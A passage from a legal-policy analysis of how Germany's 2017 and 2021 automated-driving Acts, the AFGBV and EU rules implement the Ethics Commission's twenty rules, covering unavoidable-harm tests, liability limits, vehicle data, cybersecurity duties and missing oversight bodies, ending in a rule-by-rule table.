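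The manufacturer declares that the vehicle can do this, even as its parts age, and submits a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios, from which the authority selects. Tests take place on public roads, and also in simulations and on test tracks. Every requirement of the regulation relevant to the operating area needs at least a simulated test.

The pass criteria are most precise for ordinary collision avoidance. If another vehicle cuts in and the driverless vehicle is closing on it at 60 km/h, the driverless vehicle must avoid a collision when at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact, provided all its passengers are seated and belted. If it has standing passengers, who could fall under hard braking, the limit is 3.63 seconds. When less time remains, the vehicle should brake to reduce the consequences, and it may swerve only if doing so complies with the rule on occupants and people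 outside.

None of these criteria mentions personal characteristics. Tests with pedestrian dummies show whether a vehicle stops, but they reveal little about why it avoided one person rather than another. A more direct test would run the same simulated scene twice, changing only a person's apparent age, and compare the manoeuvres. The authority could also examine the program, because manufacturers must give it access to software and algorithms on request. It must withdraw the permit if the manufacturer's declaration was false. These powers make the ban enforceable in principle, but the regulation does not oblige the authority to run either check.

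### European and United Nations rules

The European Union adopted a close counterpart in August 2022, a year after the German Act, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Under Annex II, a system must not weight people by personal characteristics when an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life" arises, which corresponds to part (c) of the German clause. Under the next provision, which corresponds to the AFGBV, protection of life outside the vehicle must not rank below protection of life inside it. "Unavoidable alternative risk" is odd in English but is a literal translation of the German, so the EU wording was probably modelled on the German.

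Under Annex II, systems should also take the vulnerability of road users into account, which gives some support to using injury predictions in the calculation above. But vulnerability may only mean that pedestrians and cyclists have no vehicle body to protect them, which has nothing to do with age. Like the German Act, the EU provisions do not settle whether a vehicle may steer towards a smaller group to save a larger one.

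*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. Its first annex changes Annex III of the earlier regulation. The ban on personal characteristics is in Annex II, so it is probably unchanged.

The UN's world forum for vehicle regulations adopted uniform rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. It is not yet clear whether they contain a counterpart to the German ban. An earlier UN framework, which Kriebitz and colleagues quote, contained only the broad principle that automated vehicles must not cause "non-tolerable risk". GlobalAutoRegs reports that, while the new rules were being prepared, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. The experts working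 on the rules noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to how a vehicle operates. German law similarly requires a driverless vehicle to detect animals and include them in its risk weighing, but gives priority to human life.

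## Liability, data and independent oversight: how far the other rules became law

Most crashes involve no choice between victims, but the law must still settle who pays, who may see the vehicle's data and which authority draws lessons from the accident. The Ethics Commission dealt with these matters in rules 10 to 12, 14, 15 and 18, and in part of rule 8.

### Who pays after a crash

Rule 10 shifts responsibility from motorists, who used to bear it alone, to the manufacturers and operators of driving systems and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Rule 11 applies the principles of product liability to damage caused by an active driving system. The commission concluded that manufacturers or operators must keep monitoring their systems after delivery and improve them where possible and reasonable.

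German traffic law starts from the keeper (Halter), the person or company that runs a vehicle on its own account. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate people whom the vehicle injures in operation, even if nobody did anything wrong. The driver is also liable under § 18, but can avoid paying by showing that they were not at fault. The two Acts kept this system and adjusted it in three places:

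- § 12 limits what victims can claim without proving fault. The normal limit per accident is €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property. The 2017 Act doubled both amounts for automated driving, to €10 million and €2 million, and the 2021 Act extended the higher limits to driverless operation.
- § 8 exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground from strict liability. The 2021 Act withdrew this exemption from vehicles in autonomous operation, which matters for slow shuttle buses.
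- The 2021 Act obliges the keeper of a driverless vehicle to take out liability insurance that also covers the Technical Supervisor.

The wording of § 12 in the Bundesregierung's bill is slightly more favourable to victims of driverless vehicles. For a car with a driver, the higher liability limit applies if the use of the automated function caused the damage, whereas for a driverless vehicle the damage need only have happened while the autonomous function was operating. The change to § 8 was still in force in July 2026, when Weidel and Chrupalla (2026), who lead the AfD in the Bundestag, proposed adding rented e-scooters to the same sentence.

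Suppose a driverless delivery van injures several pedestrians and their losses come to €12 million. They can claim €10 million from the keeper without proving fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. For the other €2 million, they would have to show that someone was at fault or that the van was defective. The insurer can try to recover its payment from the manufacturer, but it then has to establish whether the van was defective.

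Responsibility has moved from the driver to the operator, as predicted in rule 10, mainly because a driverless vehicle has no driver who could be liable. Under § 1f, the keeper must have the driving systems maintained, ensure that somebody performs the Technical Supervisor's tasks, and arrange compliance with traffic rules that software cannot follow, such as those on seat belts and loads. A keeper who delegates the supervision to someone else is normally still answerable for that person's mistakes.

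The manufacturer has duties too, but the bill's cost estimate suggests that they are much lighter. The government expected commercial keepers to spend about €10.5 million a year on complying with the new rules, and manufacturers about €300,000. These figures indicate that commercial keepers do most of the routine work, but they are a poor guide to who bears the main economic burden because they leave out the cost of developing a safe vehicle.

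The Greens objected to this approach in a motion that the Bundestag transport committee printed in its 2021 report. They argued that keepers and users can do little to prevent damage, because they can neither inspect nor influence the technical systems, and that only manufacturers can recognise the serious hazards. The motion called for more legal responsibility for manufacturers and technical supervision, sufficient total compensation, and a fair distribution of legal costs and insolvency risks. Every other party group voted against it except Die Linke, which abstained. The CDU/CSU said that liability would always come down to taking out insurance, and the SPD endorsed its coalition partner's general position.

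For accident victims, the insurance argument is largely convincing, because they get their money without having to understand the software. But insurance does not determine who ultimately bears the loss. If an insurer cannot prove a defect, keepers pay for bad software through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less financial reason to improve it. In their 2026 survey, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages praised the protection of victims but named the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the largest remaining difficulty in the liability system.

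### The new product liability law

Neither Act changed product liability, so rule 11 depended on other law. Germany's Product Liability Act of 1989 makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, but it was written when few products contained much software. Courts also require manufacturers, under general tort law, to monitor their products after sale. A manufacturer that learns of a danger may have to warn users or take further action.

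The European Union replaced the underlying directive in 2024 with Directive 2024/2853, which member states had to transpose by 9 December 2026. According to the German bill, the government chose to rewrite the 1989 Act completely, mainly to adapt it to digitalisation, the circular economy and global supply chains. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October 2026 as the date of the final vote, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had passed the law that week.

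Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law expressly covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Two of the directive's other rules also matter for automated vehicles. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after sale from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, if the manufacturer still controls the software. A court can also presume a defect under certain conditions if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

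This comes close to rule 11, including the duty to look after systems already on the road. However, the source is European law, and nothing in the bill's stated aims suggests that the ethics commission influenced it. Under the draft described in PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so older vehicles stay under the old law.

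### Who controls the data

Rule 15 concerns businesses that make money from vehicle data. Under the rule, keepers and users should decide whether to pass on their data, and those who refuse should have workable alternatives.

§ 1g of the Road Traffic Act begins with an obligation. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the consolidated text of the statute, lists thirteen kinds of data that the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store:

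1. vehicle identification number
2. position
3. number and times of use, activation and deactivation of the autonomous function
4. number and times of approvals for alternative manoeuvres
5. system monitoring data, including the software version
6. environmental and weather conditions
7. network parameters, such as transmission delay and bandwidth
8. state of the safety systems and what triggered them
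9. forward and sideways acceleration
10. speed
11. state of the lights
12. power supply
13. commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside

The occasions for storage are interventions by the Technical Supervisor, accidents and near-accidents, unplanned lane changes or swerves, and disruptions of operation. This is much more than the 2017 Act's record of who was driving, and several parties can obtain it:

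| Who | What they can obtain | Purpose and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Motor Transport Authority | All thirteen kinds, plus the Technical Supervisor's name and qualifications | Monitoring safe operation; deletion at the latest three years after the vehicle stops operating |
| Bodies that approve operating areas | The same | Checking the area and the conditions of its approval; same time limit |
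| Universities, research institutes and public planning bodies | Non-personal data passed on by the Federal Motor Transport Authority | Research in the public interest, including accident research |
| Accident victims and others involved in a claim | The stored data they need | Pursuing, settling or contesting claims; deletion at the latest when the claims expire |

The committee added the right in the last row at the Bundesrat's request. It lets a victim find out, for instance, whether the Technical Supervisor had approved an unusual manoeuvre just before the crash. Victims exercise the right against the keeper because keepers will probably hire service companies with many employees, and a victim would struggle to identify the relevant employee. Victims only have to make it credible that the vehicle was involved and that they need the data. The committee reasoned that a stricter test would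 help only people whose case was already undisputed.

None of this access is voluntary, but it hardly conflicts with rule 15, which is aimed at commercial use. The closer counterpart to that rule is § 1g(3), which requires manufacturers to explain the privacy settings in plain language and the software to give the keeper choices about how the vehicle stores and transmits data. The committee strengthened this paragraph too. The bill had required only "corresponding settings".

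Only the keeper has the choice, whereas rule 15 also mentions users. In a driverless bus, the keeper is a transport company and the passengers have no settings to adjust. The Greens had also wanted manufacturers to build vehicles that do not constantly send them personal data about keepers, passengers and supervisors. Parliament left that to general data protection law, which requires privacy-friendly default settings. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also given users of connected products rights over the data they generate.

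People outside the vehicle have even less say. Its sensors must observe pedestrians and cyclists to avoid them, and the keeper cannot consent on their behalf. The Greens asked for a rule that the vehicle normally neither stores nor transmits such data and deletes it quickly, but the Act contains no such rule. However, none of the thirteen data categories in § 1g expressly includes camera images of passers-by, so the section does not clearly oblige keepers to retain them. Any further storage must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation.

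### Protection against attacks

Rule 14 makes automated driving justifiable only if attacks on the IT systems cannot do so much harm that people permanently lose confidence in road traffic. The 2021 Act is more specific. Under § 1f(3), manufacturers must prove throughout a vehicle's development and operation that its electronics and the external systems connected to it are secure against attack. They must assess the risks, protect critical components and demonstrate a safe radio link. If they discover tampering, they must report it to the authorities immediately and take action.

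Die Linke's objection about cyberattacks overlooked these duties, which were already in the bill. A fairer criticism would be that the statute sets a goal without saying how much protection is enough. Rule 14's measure, the public's confidence, would be very hard to test before an attack.

### Safer than a human driver

Rule 2 allows approval only if automated systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The 2021 Act has no such condition. In the explanatory memorandum, the government expected accidents to fall because human error causes most of them and driverless vehicles would obey the traffic rules. This forecast leaves out errors that only software would make.

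As rule 5 recommended, the statute limits exposure to difficult situations. The authority should not approve a place as part of a vehicle's operating area if the vehicle cannot follow the traffic rules there. The memorandum mentions level crossings without barriers and roads with adjoining farm or forest tracks. The approval process then tests individual abilities, such as avoiding a car that cuts in, but does not combine the results into a comparison with human drivers.

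The 2022 European regulation on automated driving systems comes closer. Manufacturers must set criteria for the acceptable remaining risk, taking into account available data on accidents and on the performance of careful human drivers. The regulation's example is one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may justify a different measure.

Road tests alone cannot establish such a low rate before approval. If a fleet has operated for *n* hours without a death, the upper limit of its death rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a death. EU approval has so far been limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. If all 1,500 ran for ten hours every day, they would accumulate about 5.5 million hours a year and need five and a half years to reach that total. Authorities therefore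 have to rely on simulations, selected scenarios and the manufacturer's safety case. It will become clear only in operation whether a system does less harm than human drivers, and someone has to be responsible for checking this.

### The missing independent bodies

The commission wanted independent institutions for this kind of learning. In rule 8 it suggested a public agency to evaluate accidents systematically, perhaps a federal office for investigating accidents with automated vehicles. Rule 12 called for public guidance on using and programming the vehicles, reviewed by a suitable independent body. Under rule 18, self-learning systems must meet the safety requirements, and a neutral body should collect relevant traffic scenarios in a central catalogue to develop common standards and tests.

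Neither the two Acts nor the AFGBV creates any of these bodies, so the government's August 2017 promises about a scenario catalogue and a public institution did not lead to a legal mandate. The test catalogues required by the AFGBV come from individual manufacturers, so other manufacturers do not automatically learn from them.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority performs some of the oversight. It can collect operating data, pass non-personal data to accident researchers and withdraw permits, and a withdrawal takes effect even while the manufacturer contests it. But the authority belongs to the transport ministry's administration and grants the permits itself. An accident investigation might reveal a mistake in the authority's own approval, which is a good reason for having a separate agency. The bill's estimate of the authority's additional staff costs was also modest, at €900,000 a year,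 plus €300,000 for the federal IT security office.

In 2021, the FDP and the Greens both wanted more outside control of the vehicles. The FDP asked for an assessment by a recognised expert or technical testing service in addition to the manufacturer's declaration. The Greens wanted regular inspections, certification that covered machine learning, and comprehensive monitoring of vehicles in use. The coalition rejected both motions. The motions concerned technical testing more than the ethical guidance in rule 12, but they were the closest parliament came to debating an independent check.

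One argument for waiting is that a new agency would have had almost no accidents to investigate while so few driverless vehicles were in use, and existing authorities could build up expertise first. This argument gets weaker as fleets grow, and it never applied to the scenario catalogue, which would have been most useful before approval.

### Evaluation, approvals and later reforms

Under § 1l, the ministry was to evaluate the 2021 Act scientifically after the end of 2023 and report to the Bundestag, with a possible second evaluation by 2030. The bill sets no deadline for the first report. It lists three subjects in particular: the effects on the development of autonomous driving, compatibility with data protection law, and findings from test permits. Liability, unavoidable harm and the comparison with human drivers are not listed, although the ministry may include them.

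There has been little regular operation to evaluate. By late May 2026, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached the German market in significant numbers. Many cities had Level 4 trials in public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during the year. Trials differ legally from the driverless service that the 2021 Act was meant to permit, because a test permit requires a supervisor on site. Studies and companies named the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the largest obstacle, since manufacturers need to sell the same vehicle outside Germany.

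Reforms since 2021 have mostly dealt with such practical problems. A 2025 regulation allows a person to steer a vehicle remotely, which goes further than the Technical Supervisor's power to approve manoeuvres. In January 2026 the Bundestag published a government bill to replace the outdated phrase "highly or fully automated", and the statute now says "automated". The statute also accepts an EU type approval for a driverless vehicle in place of a German operating permit. This makes the European safety criteria, including the comparison with human drivers, more important in Germany.

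### The twenty rules in German law

In the table, "enacted" means that at least one of the two Acts contains the rule's main demand, and "partly enacted" means that the Acts contain only a weaker or narrower version. "Left to other law" covers rules on subjects governed mainly by the constitution, European law or general German law. The classification describes the content of the law and does not imply that the commission caused it.

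| Rule | Subject | Result | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety as the first aim | Partly enacted | § 1e(2) no. 2(a); no general statement of purpose |
| 2 | Less harm than human drivers | Left to other law | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
| 3 | Official approval and monitoring | Enacted | §§ 1a(3), 1e(1) and (4), 1g(4) |
| 4 | Personal freedom balanced against the safety of others | Left to other law | Article 2 of the Basic Law |
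| 5 | Preventing critical situations | Enacted | §§ 1d(2), 1e(2) nos. 2(a), 3 and 7 |
| 6 | Doubts about compulsory use | Not enacted | No ban on compulsion, but §§ 1a and 1e only permit use |
| 7 | Human life before animals and property | Partly enacted | § 1e(2) no. 2(b); no express priority for minor injuries |
| 8 | Limits of programming for dilemmas; accident agency | Not enacted | No agency; § 1g(5) lets researchers use data |
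| 9 | No selection of victims | Partly enacted | § 1e(2) no. 2(c); AFGBV on people outside the vehicle |
| 10 | Responsibility of manufacturers and operators | Partly enacted | §§ 1f, 8 and 12; strict liability stays with the keeper |
| 11 | Product liability and monitoring | Left to other law | Product Liability Act and general tort law |
| 12 | Public guidance with independent review | Not enacted | Only a manufacturer's declaration, § 1f(3) no. 4 |
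| 13 | No total surveillance through central control | Left to other law | General Data Protection Regulation |
| 14 | Security against attacks | Enacted | §§ 1e(2) no. 10, 1f(3) nos. 1 to 3 and 6 |
| 15 | Control over vehicle data | Partly enacted | § 1g(3), for keepers only |
| 16 | Clear division between driver and system | Partly enacted | §§ 1a, 1b and 63a; no required display of the mode |
| 17 | No abrupt handover | Partly enacted | § 1a(2) no. 5, without a minimum time |
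| 18 | Safe learning systems; scenario catalogue | Partly enacted | § 1e(2) applies to all driverless systems; no neutral catalogue |
| 19 | Safe state in an emergency | Enacted | §§ 1d(4) and 1e(2); UN rules for cars with a driver |
| 20 | Education of users | Not enacted | § 1f(3) no. 5 covers only people who operate driverless vehicles |
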